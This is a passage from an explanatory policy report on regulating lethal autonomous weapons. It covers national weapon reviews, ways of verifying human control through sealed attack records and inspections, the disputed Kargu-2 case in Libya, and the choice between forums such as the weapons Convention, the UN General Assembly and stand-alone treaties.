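In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked negotiators to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to these measures, because it wanted the measures to become legal rules. Reviews are the easiest measure to start with, since most states already have to conduct them. In the last week of talks, Mexico said that reviews were needed to identify in advance the conditions for lawful use, according to a UN transcript.

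### UNIDIR's field manual

Two reviewers can have the same test results and still disagree about the law. UNIDIR's collection of scenarios, which is also useful for testing definitions, could help them find out why. UNIDIR announced the collection as a field manual and published it on 15 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR)*.

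*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) contains scenarios of air, land and naval operations in wars between states and in civil wars, each with questions about humanitarian law. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina suggest that states could use the scenarios to compare their interpretations of the law, and they expect them to help states with little capacity to model such operations themselves. UNIDIR held four workshops on the scenarios for delegates during the expert group's last session, according to UNODA (2026).

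Suppose several defence ministries considered the valley road case using an invented munition that had succeeded in all 300 of its trials, so that none had to reveal anything about a real weapon. One ministry might approve a launch over 100 civilian vehicles because stopping the tanks was urgent, while another might demand 6,000 trials first. Delegates could then ask whether the two disagreed about the value of the target, the acceptable risk or the meaning of "feasible" precautions. If governments published their answers, drafters could see where they already shared an interpretation and where the treaty would have to supply one.

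### Whether better reviews would be enough

Opponents of a treaty can argue that good national reviews make one unnecessary. Reviewers examine a particular weapon and its test results, while negotiators have to write rules that suit both a ship's gun and a swarm of drones. A ministry can also tighten its conditions within days of an accident, without asking 127 other governments. *International Law and Weapons Review*, a book on Article 36, argues that the article is broad enough to cover new military technology and lets each state choose a review process that suits it. This argument is persuasive on technical matters, because no treaty could list the right test conditions for every munition.

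Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews. One army might approve a munition for use in towns while another restricted the same model to open country, and outsiders might never know. The reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon, and they apply the law as their own government reads it. If that government thinks humanitarian law allows autonomous weapons to target people, even an excellent review will not stop it from buying weapons that do. Better reviews can improve compliance with a rule but cannot resolve disagreements between governments about what the rule should be.

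A small state that imports munitions may lack the money for thousands of trials, and the seller's figures may come from terrain very different from its own. Turkey has objected to any duty to share source code or training data, but the buyer could manage without either if the seller had to provide the test conditions, the number of trials and the error rates.

A new instrument could make such a handover compulsory and require every review to include at least a written statement of intended use, tests at a stated level of confidence, recorded limits on use and new tests after each update. If the instrument were a treaty, these duties would bind every state that joined it, including those that had never joined Additional Protocol I. A state could meet the minimum review requirements for its own weapons without publishing its test results, which should weaken objections about military and commercial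 secrets. Other governments would still need evidence that the reviews had taken place.

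## Verifying compliance

A defence ministry can test a munition thoroughly and still fail to convince neighbouring states that it did. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep their treaty obligations. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as exchanging information, that reassures others without proving compliance. The physicist Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, found it striking that the debate on autonomous weapons had paid so little attention to verification, which governments used to put high on the agenda when they considered an arms control treaty.

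### What an inspector would have to establish

Depending on the rule, an inspector might need to find out what a weapon can do, how its users configured it, or what happened in a particular attack.

| Proposed rule | Fact to establish | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Whether the software accepts a person as a target | Software, test results |
| Limits on area, time and number of attacks | How the user set the weapon | Settings file, launch time, place of each strike |
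| A person chooses each target, if a state says its weapon is not autonomous | Who or what picked the object | Operator's console, radio link |
| Only targets that are military by nature | What the weapon aimed at | Wreckage, pictures, witnesses |
| No transfers of prohibited weapons | Who supplied the weapon | Serial numbers, shipping records |

Paragraph 25 of the September report describes autonomous weapons by their capabilities, which are the hardest of these facts to check from outside. Settings, such as a time limit, are easier to check. Suppose the officer on the valley road launched the munition at 14:00 with a time limit of one hour, and villagers saw it strike at 15:40. Anyone who knew the launch time and the limit could tell, without seeing the code, that something had gone wrong.

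### Why autonomy is hard to see

A ban on all armed drones would be fairly simple to check, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and the points under the wings where weapons attach. But by Altmann's count, around 40 countries already have armed drones and about 30 develop or build them, so few governments would consider such a ban.

The same drone can be remotely piloted or autonomous. Depending on the setting, its onboard computer finds a vehicle and either waits for the operator's command or attacks at once. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a group of academics who favour a ban, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that changing modes could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

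Inspectors could ask to read the software, but armies would consider this far too intrusive. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) adds that even clearly written code is hard to interpret, and that a state might obscure it on purpose. Software trained on examples is even harder to interpret. Even a perfect inspection would show only what was installed at the time, since the army could install another version the next day.

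Inspectors can sometimes tell from the outside that a weapon is autonomous. If a vehicle has neither a cockpit nor a radio link, they can reasonably conclude that it was designed to act alone. But a radio link doesn't show that a vehicle depends on a human operator, because the software may not need the link. An American government commission on AI called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for technical means of verifying it.

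Gubrud and Altmann hoped in 2013 that states would struggle to hide the large tests that powerful autonomous weapons require. That may still be true of swarms meant to destroy warships, but testing a small drone that recognises vehicles takes only a field and a few old trucks, so it is easier to hide.

Manufacturers often advertise the capability anyway. In May 2026 the Turkish arms company STM (2026) announced that 20 of its Kargu loitering munitions, under a single operator, had attacked targets with live warheads at an exercise attended by personnel from 50 countries. It called this the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". But sales language is poor evidence about any particular attack. In an earlier press release, STM called a Kargu with a radio-seeking sensor "fully autonomous" but also described it diving at its target "under operator control".

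### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known dispute over whether a weapon acted autonomously concerns a munition from the same family. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country, reported that drones and loitering munitions had hunted down Khalifa Haftar's convoys and retreating troops during fighting with the Tripoli government in 2020. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, as a lethal autonomous weapons system, and said that such systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

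Commentators soon debated whether a machine had killed someone on its own for the first time. The panel's evidence does not answer that.

| Question | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Did the Kargu-2 reach Libya? | Yes. The panel identified the transfer on 27 May 2020 and held Turkey responsible |
| Did anyone use it in the fighting? | Yes, according to the panel, which gave no date or place for a strike |
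| Could it attack without a radio link? | Probably. The panel said so, and STM advertised an autonomous mode |
| Did it choose its own target in a particular attack? | Unknown |
| Did such an attack kill anyone? | Unknown |

The panel cited no source for its statement on how the weapons were programmed. It attributed the attacks on convoys to remotely operated drones "or" autonomous weapons, so readers cannot tell which type carried out which attack. Its mention of "significant casualties" a few lines later referred to lost air-defence systems.

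Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that the weapon could attack people autonomously, but that nobody outside knew whether an operator had decided to use it that way. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations was less impressed by the affair. She told The New York Times in *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) that several armies had already used loitering munitions, some of them quite autonomous, and that the panel had not said how much human control there was.

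Turkish officials denied the allegation. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkish defence procurement, as saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for issuing the final order. He added that Turkey could field the autonomous capability if it wanted to. The EurAsian Times reports that STM's chief executive insisted an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack. Neither statement settles the matter, because the panel was writing about Turkish-backed Libyan forces, who may not have followed Turkish procedures.

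Better witnesses would not have helped much. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* points out that an autonomous drone looks just like any other from the ground. Even taking the weapon apart does not always show what it can do. A recording of nearby radio traffic might have shown that no operator was in contact with the drone, but an operator could have chosen the target before losing the link. To establish whether the drone chose its own target, investigators would have needed its settings and the operator's log, and whoever launched the drone had those.

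The panel did establish who had supplied the weapon, as its job required. It used satellite images, shipping and flight records, and confidential sources, and it identified one type of drone from pictures of wreckage with more than 80% confidence. Ordinary investigators can therefore check a ban on transfers far more easily than a rule about who chose a target. This is a good reason to restore the provision on transfers that negotiators removed in September 2026.

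In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021), the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu considers it misguided to argue about whether the drone was the first robot to kill someone. He would rather know whether it could tell fighters from civilians and spare wounded or surrendering people. Those are better questions for a court, but an investigator would need even more data to answer them, including the drone's camera footage.

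### From declarations to inspections

States can choose among several measures, of which declarations reveal the least. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), states exchange photographs of their main types of weapons and details such as a tank's weight and gun calibre. Altmann suggests similar exchanges for uncrewed weapons. A useful declaration would also state which types can select targets by themselves, what classes of target they accept and how long they can search. A government could lie, but a false declaration would give investigators a specific statement to disprove.

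States could also exchange their weapon reviews. Blanchard and Goussac note that Christof Heyns, the UN expert who raised the alarm in 2013, had called for transparency in such reviews. Sharing full reviews would be dangerous, because an enemy who learned that a munition fails in snow would move its tanks when it snowed. States could instead share summaries that leave out the error rates and give only the intended use, the number of trials and the limits the reviewers imposed.

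In an observed demonstration, an army invites foreign officers to watch the weapon work. They could see it stay inside a set area, or break off an attack when an operator orders it to. A demonstration can prove that a weapon has an off-switch, but not that it lacks an autonomous mode, because the army can leave that mode off.

Incident reporting would require armies to disclose attacks that went wrong. Because this depends on their candour, a treaty body would also need other sources. Altmann suggests interviewing witnesses and searching the internet. A reaction too fast for a human would be one warning sign. If 20 munitions hit 20 vehicles within ten seconds, an operator who approved each strike at the last moment would have had half a second for each. But the operator might have marked all 20 vehicles beforehand, so the speed would justify only a request for the records.

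The two most demanding measures are on-site inspections and sealed records of attacks, and they work best together. Inspectors visiting a base cannot see how software behaves, but they can count weapons, compare serial numbers with a register and check that recording devices are in place. Altmann would give this work to an international organisation, because mutual inspection by states suits a regional agreement better than a worldwide treaty.

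### Sealing the record of an attack

Gubrud and Altmann's solution to the software problem is to stop looking for a hidden autonomous mode. They would check afterwards whether a person controlled each attack. Their scheme assumes a treaty that allows remotely operated weapons but requires a human to select every target, and it has six steps:

1. **Identify.** The operator and the commander carry physical keys with their identity codes, and the weapon does not work without them.
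2. **Record.** The console stores the video and data shown to the operator, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands.
3. **Seal.** The system computes a short code, called a hash, from the part of the record that covers the final moments up to the order to attack. A "glass box", so called because its design is open to everyone, stores this code with the exact time.
4. **Match.** A second glass box on the weapon notes when it fires. The console sends its code to this box straight after the attack, which shows that the two were in contact. The time on the console must be earlier than the time of firing.
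5. **Deposit.** Inspectors from the treaty organisation collect the codes on regular visits. The army keeps the records themselves.
6. **Challenge.** If there is enough evidence of an illegal attack, the organisation asks for the record, computes its hash again and compares the result with the deposited code.

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the video produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash. So an army cannot edit a record without detection after depositing its hash, and the organisation does not learn what happened in the attack until the army hands over the record.

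Altmann's 2024 version adds that the organisation could ask for records at random as well as after a complaint. It would wait until the records no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. He also covers munitions that destroy their glass boxes when they explode. Such a munition would send its data to the console just before impact, and the console would compute both codes.

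This last part is the weakest, because it needs a working radio link at the moment of attack. Armies want autonomy largely because enemies jam those links. If the data never arrive, investigators cannot tell whether a munition chose its own target or lost contact while homing on one its operator had chosen.

The two-tier approach would need a different record because it permits some autonomous weapons. Before launching over the valley, the officer could seal a mission file containing the target profile, the search area of ten square kilometres, the one-hour limit and the name of the person who approved the launch. The munition would not have to send back any data. If it struck outside the area or after the hour, investigators could establish this from the file and the place and time of the explosion. The launcher should compute the code that seals the file from the settings it loads, because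 an officer could otherwise seal a file with strict limits and load looser ones.

A matching code proves that nobody has changed the record since the army sealed it, but the record could have been false from the start. An army might stage a video, and even a genuine video of a hand on a button cannot show whether the operator had looked at the target. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a command came from a particular person is difficult, and they aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge.

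Both sides must also trust the glass boxes. Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty with their instruments. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), the procedure under New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, mainly tested whether radiation detectors responded to a known source and did little or nothing to check their software for tampering. Experts still had no complete solution after decades of work on nuclear treaties, so an open design for the glass box is a good first step but does not guarantee that both sides can trust it.

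### How many records to check

A treaty organisation could not study every attack in a long war, but it could check a random sample of the deposited records. If 1% of the records show a violation and the organisation picks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of records that show a violation | Chance of finding at least one in 300 | Records needed for a 95% chance |
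|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The reviewers' skill matters, but the size of the war hardly does, because 300 records are about as informative about 100,000 attacks as about 10,000. If reviewers recognise only half the violations they see, a true rate of 1% is as hard to detect as 0.5%, and the chance of finding at least one violation in the 300 records falls to 78%.

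These checks cover only records that exist and are authentic. If an army carries out 10,000 attacks, 100 of them illegal, and does not record 90 of the illegal ones, the archive contains 9,910 records, including ten violations. A check of 300 records has only about a one in four chance of finding any of the ten. If the army left out all 100, the archive would show no violations.

The organisation can counter this by starting from attacks instead of records. It would choose 300 strikes that it knows about from wreckage, satellite pictures or witnesses, and ask the army for the record of each. In the same example, a random sample of 300 strikes would have more than a 90% chance of including at least one with no record. Gubrud and Altmann also propose registering every remotely operated weapon, so that investigators could look up the serial number on a fragment. A registered weapon that exploded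 without leaving a code would be strong evidence of a violation.

In practice, a sample of strikes would not be random. Investigators hear about explosions in towns and miss those in forests, and when both sides fly the same model of weapon, investigators may not know which side carried out a strike. The bias toward towns matters less than it seems, because civilians are most at risk in the places with the most witnesses.

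### What existing treaties provide

Earlier weapons treaties range from permanent inspectors to no checks at all.

| Treaty | Reports | Checks by others |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Stocks and relevant factories | Routine inspections, and short-notice inspections anywhere at another party's request |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Stocks, mined areas and national measures, every year | Requests for clarification, then fact-finding missions |
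| Amended mines protocol, 1996 | National measures, every year | Consultation only |
| Laser protocol, 1995 | None | None |

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. By 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the stocks that members had declared. But after Syria joined in 2013, inspectors found gaps in its declaration, and investigators later held its air force responsible for several chemical attacks. They based these findings on samples, witnesses and munition fragments, as investigators of an autonomous attack would have to. Although a laboratory can identify sarin in soil, it cannot tell from a crater sample whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

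The convention also allows any party to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. No government used this right in the treaty's first 25 years. A wrong accusation is embarrassing, and the accused government may retaliate with an accusation of its own. Random checks of sealed records avoid this problem because they don't require an accusation.

Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a party that suspects another of a violation can request clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other has 28 days to reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the parties can send up to nine experts for up to 14 days. In practice, governments have preferred to talk privately, and outside groups have done much of the checking. Gubrud and Altmann regard the campaigners' annual survey, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, as the de facto verification for the mine and cluster munition treaties.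 Publicity can work. After journalists and campaigners reported new minefields near the capital, Yemen admitted in 2013 that its forces had broken the Mine Ban Treaty two years earlier.

The Convention's own provisions are much weaker, and none of them lets one party inspect another. The amended mines protocol obliges parties to report each year, to consult one another about problems and to punish people who kill or injure civilians in breach of its rules. In 2006 the parties added a procedure for the whole Convention, under which states submit national reports and can ask a pool of experts for help with their own obligations.

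A protocol on autonomous weapons could realistically copy the annual reports and the 28-day deadline from the Mine Ban Treaty. Inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention would probably be blocked under the consensus rule, since in 2023 India opposed even a commitment to investigate incidents.

### Recent research on verifying AI

Researchers have recently written a good deal about verifying international agreements on AI, but mostly about very large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, sets out six layers of verification for large-scale development and deployment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical methods do not work yet, but that access, such as letting inspectors into data centres, can often replace them.

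That conclusion does not carry over to weapons. Companies train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that are hard to hide. A munition's software runs on a small chip inside its casing, and an army may store ten thousand such munitions in sheds. An inspector cannot tell a munition's settings from the outside. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* also expects detailed regulation of mobile AI devices such as weapons to face severe political challenges.

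In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) argues for checking compliance after the fact with drone forensics, the methods investigators use to recover data from captured or crashed drones. Forensics would complement sealed records well because it does not need the suspected army's cooperation. Munitions that explode leave little to examine, but some fail to detonate, and jamming brings others down nearly whole.

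*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. For autonomous weapons, that would mean agreeing on a format for records now, even if armies at first keep the records only for themselves.

### Is an unverifiable rule worth having?

Sceptics argue that a treaty nobody can check would restrain only the countries that honestly comply. If one side secretly keeps an autonomous mode and uses it in a crisis, the side that gave it up may lose its aircraft in the first hour. Fear of this gives even well-meaning governments a reason to cheat. In February 2026, fewer than half of the countries at a summit on military AI signed even a non-binding commitment, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international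 agreements on AI* (2026). The Dutch defence minister called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side would gain if all held back but fears being the only one to do so.

The objection also matters in practice in Washington, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Doubts about verification were a major issue in 1999, when senators rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, and the United States still has not ratified it.

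Supporters answer that much of the law of war has no inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann cite three bans that states regularly respect: those on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers. These examples offer limited support because none of the three weapons gives an army much that it cannot get in other ways, so states give up little by obeying the bans. Nasu argues that weapons treaties work only where states share a political interest and where a weapon's drawbacks outweigh its military benefit. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because armies expect a great deal from them.

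How much verification a rule needs depends on what the rule is for. An army that limits its munitions to an hour of operation and keeps them out of towns protects civilians whether or not its enemy does the same, and it rarely loses a battle by doing so. Such rules are worth having even with weak verification, as is the ban on attacking civilians. But an army that obeyed a ban on autonomous weapons that target infantry might lose a position if its enemy cheated, so its government will want evidence that the enemy is complying.

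Cheating would also give a state a smaller lead than it does with missiles or warships. If an autonomous mode is a software setting, a state that discovers a violation could respond in kind within days, provided it has the software. The ability to respond so quickly also makes the treaty fragile, because one proven violation could end restraint on both sides. A ban on use is therefore safer to accept without strong verification than a ban on development, which would leave compliant states without the software to respond.

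Even perfect verification would not enforce a treaty. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that no outside authority can force a state to keep an arms control agreement, so states generally rely on reciprocity. Evidence is still valuable because it lets other governments respond to an actual violation rather than a rumour.

Altmann notes that some governments have used doubts about verification as a pretext to avoid arguing openly against arms control. Negotiators can test for this by asking a sceptical delegation which measures it would accept. A government that worries about cheating should want at least declarations and records, so one that rejects even those probably objects to the rule itself.

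### Military secrecy

Records of attacks contain information that armies have good reason to hide, such as the quality of their sensors, their tactics and the names of operators. The sealed-record scheme addresses much of this concern because the army keeps the data, releases them only after a delay and can choose which verified details to show. Turkey's refusal to share source code or training data would not block the scheme, which requires neither.

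A thief who stole the scheme's database of codes would learn how many attacks an army had made and exactly when, because each code comes with a time stamp. Gubrud and Altmann therefore go too far when they write that the database would give away only "strings of gibberish". During a war, the timing and number of attacks could reveal the start of an offensive or a shortage of munitions. An army could avoid this by combining each day's codes into a single hash and depositing only that. It would disclose the full list later, and the organisation could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it.

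If a state may choose which records to release, it may leave out the relevant part and cite security. An army could also destroy incriminating records and report them lost. A protocol should therefore specify the consequences of failing to produce a record. It could treat the attack as a presumed violation unless the state offers other evidence, such as by letting a few neutral experts view the file in a secure room.

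States might also misuse challenges to harass one another. A yearly quota would limit this, and Gubrud suggests one for random checks too.

### Pilot studies that could start now

Altmann estimates that the technology would add very little to the cost of a weapon, since armies already record remotely controlled attacks as a matter of routine. Nobody has shown that the whole scheme works in the field. Nuclear experts faced a similar gap and closed part of it with rehearsals. In the UK–Norway Initiative, for example, the two countries practised inspecting the dismantlement of a mock warhead, with Norway playing the nuclear power. A few interested governments could do the same for autonomous weapons, without needing consensus from the Convention's 128 parties:

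- **Seal and cheat.** One army seals the records of 500 simulated attacks, and a team of its own specialists secretly alters, stages or omits some of them. Another army tries to find out which. If the cheats succeed, engineers learn what to fix before anyone relies on the system.
- **Guess the mode.** A drone makes 100 attack runs, and a coin toss decides whether a person or the software picks the target. Foreign observers watch and write down which it was. Pure guessing would produce 59 or more correct answers less than 5% of the time, so a higher score would mean that observers can see something after all.
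- **Read the wreckage.** Laboratories receive the remains of munitions with known settings, some exploded and some merely crashed, and report what they can recover.
- **Jam the link.** Testers measure how often a munition's last data reach the console under electronic attack. This would show whether Altmann's method for munitions that destroy themselves is practical.
- **Record a ship's gun.** A navy tries to log a defensive engagement that lasts four seconds, in which nobody has time to approve each shot. The record would need to show who switched on the automatic mode, when, and for what arc of sky.
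- **Exchange declarations.** Several states fill in the same form for weapons they already own, and discover which questions they will not answer.

The first trials could run on computers in early 2027, in time for a working paper at the expert group's session starting on 30 August. Governments that wanted to go further could start depositing codes from real operations with a trusted intermediary, which Altmann proposes as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists. An army accused of an autonomous attack could then produce a record that its accusers had reason to believe.

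## Choosing the forum and the legal form

Governments can test sealed records and compare weapon reviews in small groups, but they need a forum in which to adopt the rules. The expert group must recommend a legal form by 2028, and any party can block that recommendation. Supporters of a treaty therefore need to know what they could do in another forum and what they would lose by leaving this one.

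They have four main routes. The dates below assume that work starts in 2027 and goes about as fast as it did for the earlier treaties described in this section.

| Route | Who decides | Who would probably join | When rules could apply | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol to the Convention | The 128 parties, by consensus | Most supporters, and any major power that accepts the text | About 2031 | One objection |
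| Treaty under a General Assembly mandate | All UN members, by vote unless they choose consensus | Most supporters, few major powers | 2032 to 2035 | A lost vote, or a consensus rule in the mandate |
| Treaty among willing states | The states that take part, under their own rules | Supporters, and some allies of the major powers | 2029 to 2030 | No government willing to lead and pay |
| Non-binding instrument | Whoever endorses it | Possibly some major powers | On the day of endorsement | Nothing formal, but governments can ignore it |

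### A protocol to the Convention

Under Article 5 of the Convention, a protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have notified their consent to be bound. For a state that joins later, it takes effect six months after that state's notification. Around 100 governments say they want binding rules, so 20 is a low threshold, and most of the delay would come from national parliaments. The laser protocol was adopted in October 1995 and entered into force in July 1998. The protocol on unexploded munitions took from November 2003 to November 2006. If the parties adopted a protocol in November 2028 and ratified it at that pace, it would enter into force in the second half of 2031.

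The laser protocol also shows that consensus can depend on a government changing its policy. Sweden and the Red Cross had pressed for a ban for years, but the United States resisted, and better drafting would not have overcome that. In September 1995, weeks before the parties met in Vienna, the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the parties adopted the ban in October. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all since joined.

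A majority of the parties can force negotiations to start. Under Article 8 of the Convention, any party may propose a protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who must convene a conference of all states if a majority of the parties (65 of 128) agree. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this route if the Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations. According to the UN transcript, Panama also raised it in September, citing a paper on options by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore.

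By the campaign's count, 70 parties wanted to move to negotiations, so a proposal would fail if six of them declined to support it. Some might decline. France, for example, said in September that it would like a negotiating mandate but would work towards whatever mandate could win consensus.

The conference would then face the same obstacle. Article 8 requires it to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the Convention by consensus. Opponents would insist on consensus again, and Iran and North Korea, which are not parties, could also take part. The conference could still be worth holding, because it would give supporters a complete treaty text and a public record of who had blocked it.

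### How states banned mines and cluster munitions

Governments have twice left the Convention to write a stricter treaty. In May 1996 its parties agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. That October, Canada invited other governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in December. The United States took part in Oslo but withdrew its proposed changes. Blanchard and Goussac say that withdrawing them helped the others adopt the treaty. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, 29 months after Canada's invitation.

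Negotiations on cluster munitions followed a similar course after Israel used the weapons in Lebanon in 2006. In November of that year, the Convention's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway started separate talks in February 2007. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin. Blanchard and Goussac write that Britain's decision to support the text brought in other countries with stockpiles. The treaty entered into force on 1 August 2010.

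Meanwhile, the Convention's parties had begun to negotiate their own protocol on cluster munitions. The draft of November 2011 would have banned those made before 1980 and let states keep newer ones under conditions. The United States said the ban would immediately outlaw more than two million American munitions. But about 50 states that wanted stricter rules, many of them members of the 2008 treaty, used the consensus rule to block the draft because it would have given new legal cover to weapons that treaty had just banned.

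The order of events may have mattered. The weak protocol on mines came first, the ban followed 19 months later, and many states now belong to both. The ban on cluster munitions came before any protocol, and the protocol then failed, so the countries with the largest stockpiles ended up with no new rules. Two cases are not much evidence, but a government that wants both a modest protocol with the major powers and a stricter treaty without them has some reason to get the protocol first.

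### Treaties through the General Assembly

UN members began work on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, in December 2006. They later agreed to a US demand that the negotiating conference decide by consensus. The talks failed in July 2012, when the United States asked for more time, and again in March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text. Supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in December 2014.

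If Russia or the United States blocked a finished protocol in 2028, supporters could take it to the UN General Assembly for a vote, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013. That treaty's membership shows how hard it is to predict who will join. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019. China abstained in the 2013 vote and joined in 2020.

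The nuclear ban treaty went much faster. In December 2016 the Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations that did not require consensus. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the text, the Netherlands voted against, and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

Several of the diplomats whom Blanchard and Goussac interviewed were wary of repeating this with autonomous weapons. Some regretted that supporters had rushed the nuclear treaty and taken it outside the UN. In fact, the General Assembly convened the conference that negotiated the treaty, and it met at UN headquarters. The diplomats were also concerned that the treaty does not serve the interests of many states that stayed out, which is harder to dismiss.

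The Convention covers only armed conflict. An Assembly mandate would have the clear advantage of letting negotiators also write rules for police forces and border guards, which would address one of the Red Cross's main reasons for wanting to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

### How the Assembly has voted

The UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. They go first to its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, and then to the full Assembly.

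| Vote | For–against–abstained | Share in favour | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | 93% | The Secretary-General should collect governments' views |
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | 91% | Same resolution |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | 90% | Hold consultations in New York |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156–5–8 | 92% | The expert group should finish its elements, with a view to negotiations |
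| First Committee, October 2026 | 163–5–9 | 92% | The Convention's parties should move to negotiations |

The number of votes in favour varies mainly because some delegations miss the vote. Support has stayed between 90% and 93% of votes cast, even though the requests have become much stronger.

The group of opponents has changed more. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting against the first resolution in committee. All but Niger opposed it again in the Assembly that December, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. A year later, India and Mali no longer voted against, and North Korea, which had abstained in the 2023 committee vote, joined Belarus and Russia in opposition.

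The five opponents in the October 2026 committee vote were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, 日本時事新聞 reports. In the 2023 committee vote, the United States had supported the resolution and Israel had abstained. China abstained both times.

The stronger wording may explain some of this, since a government can ask for a report without wanting a treaty. But American policy had also changed. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States and Russia opposed two other resolutions in November 2025. One, on military AI in general, passed by 166 votes to 5. The other, on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

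The 163 votes of October 2026 do not show that 163 states would negotiate in New York. The resolution asked the Convention's parties to act, so governments that want to stay in Geneva could support it. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites a lower campaign figure of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, with about a dozen opposed. If supporters proposed a negotiating conference, they should expect to lose some of those 130 as well.

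The New York consultations of May 2025 tested the Assembly as a forum on a small scale. All UN members could attend, along with observers, campaigners, scientists and arms companies. Participants discussed human rights, ethics and the risk of an arms race, which get little time in Geneva. The topics came from a report by the Secretary-General based on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

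The organisers took care not to compete with the expert group. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch government's briefing to the meeting, quotes the group's mandate and calls it "a carefully crafted formula". Blanchard and Goussac found that the Assembly's work had no clear long-term plan because governments did not want to seem to be giving up on Geneva. Many supporters valued the work in New York mostly as a way to put pressure on the Convention.

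### Declarations and summits

The United States launched a political declaration on military AI at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. It set out non-binding principles and best practices based on Pentagon policies (Breaking Defense, 2023). Only governments that endorse the declaration may attend its follow-up meetings, which mainly help like-minded states build expertise.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits with the one in The Hague. China endorsed the first summit's joint statement but not the second's, which more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed in Seoul in 2024. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the text at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026. The United States, China, Russia and Israel were not among them.

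The third text was meant to turn the earlier principles into practice, so it demanded more than the Seoul text, in which governments had promised little more than to keep discussing practical measures. The greater demands may have cost it some support, which suggests that the major powers support a non-binding text mainly while it remains vague.

The UN has also started to discuss military AI as a whole. At a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, delegates considered options ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend and that Russia opposed any binding measure.

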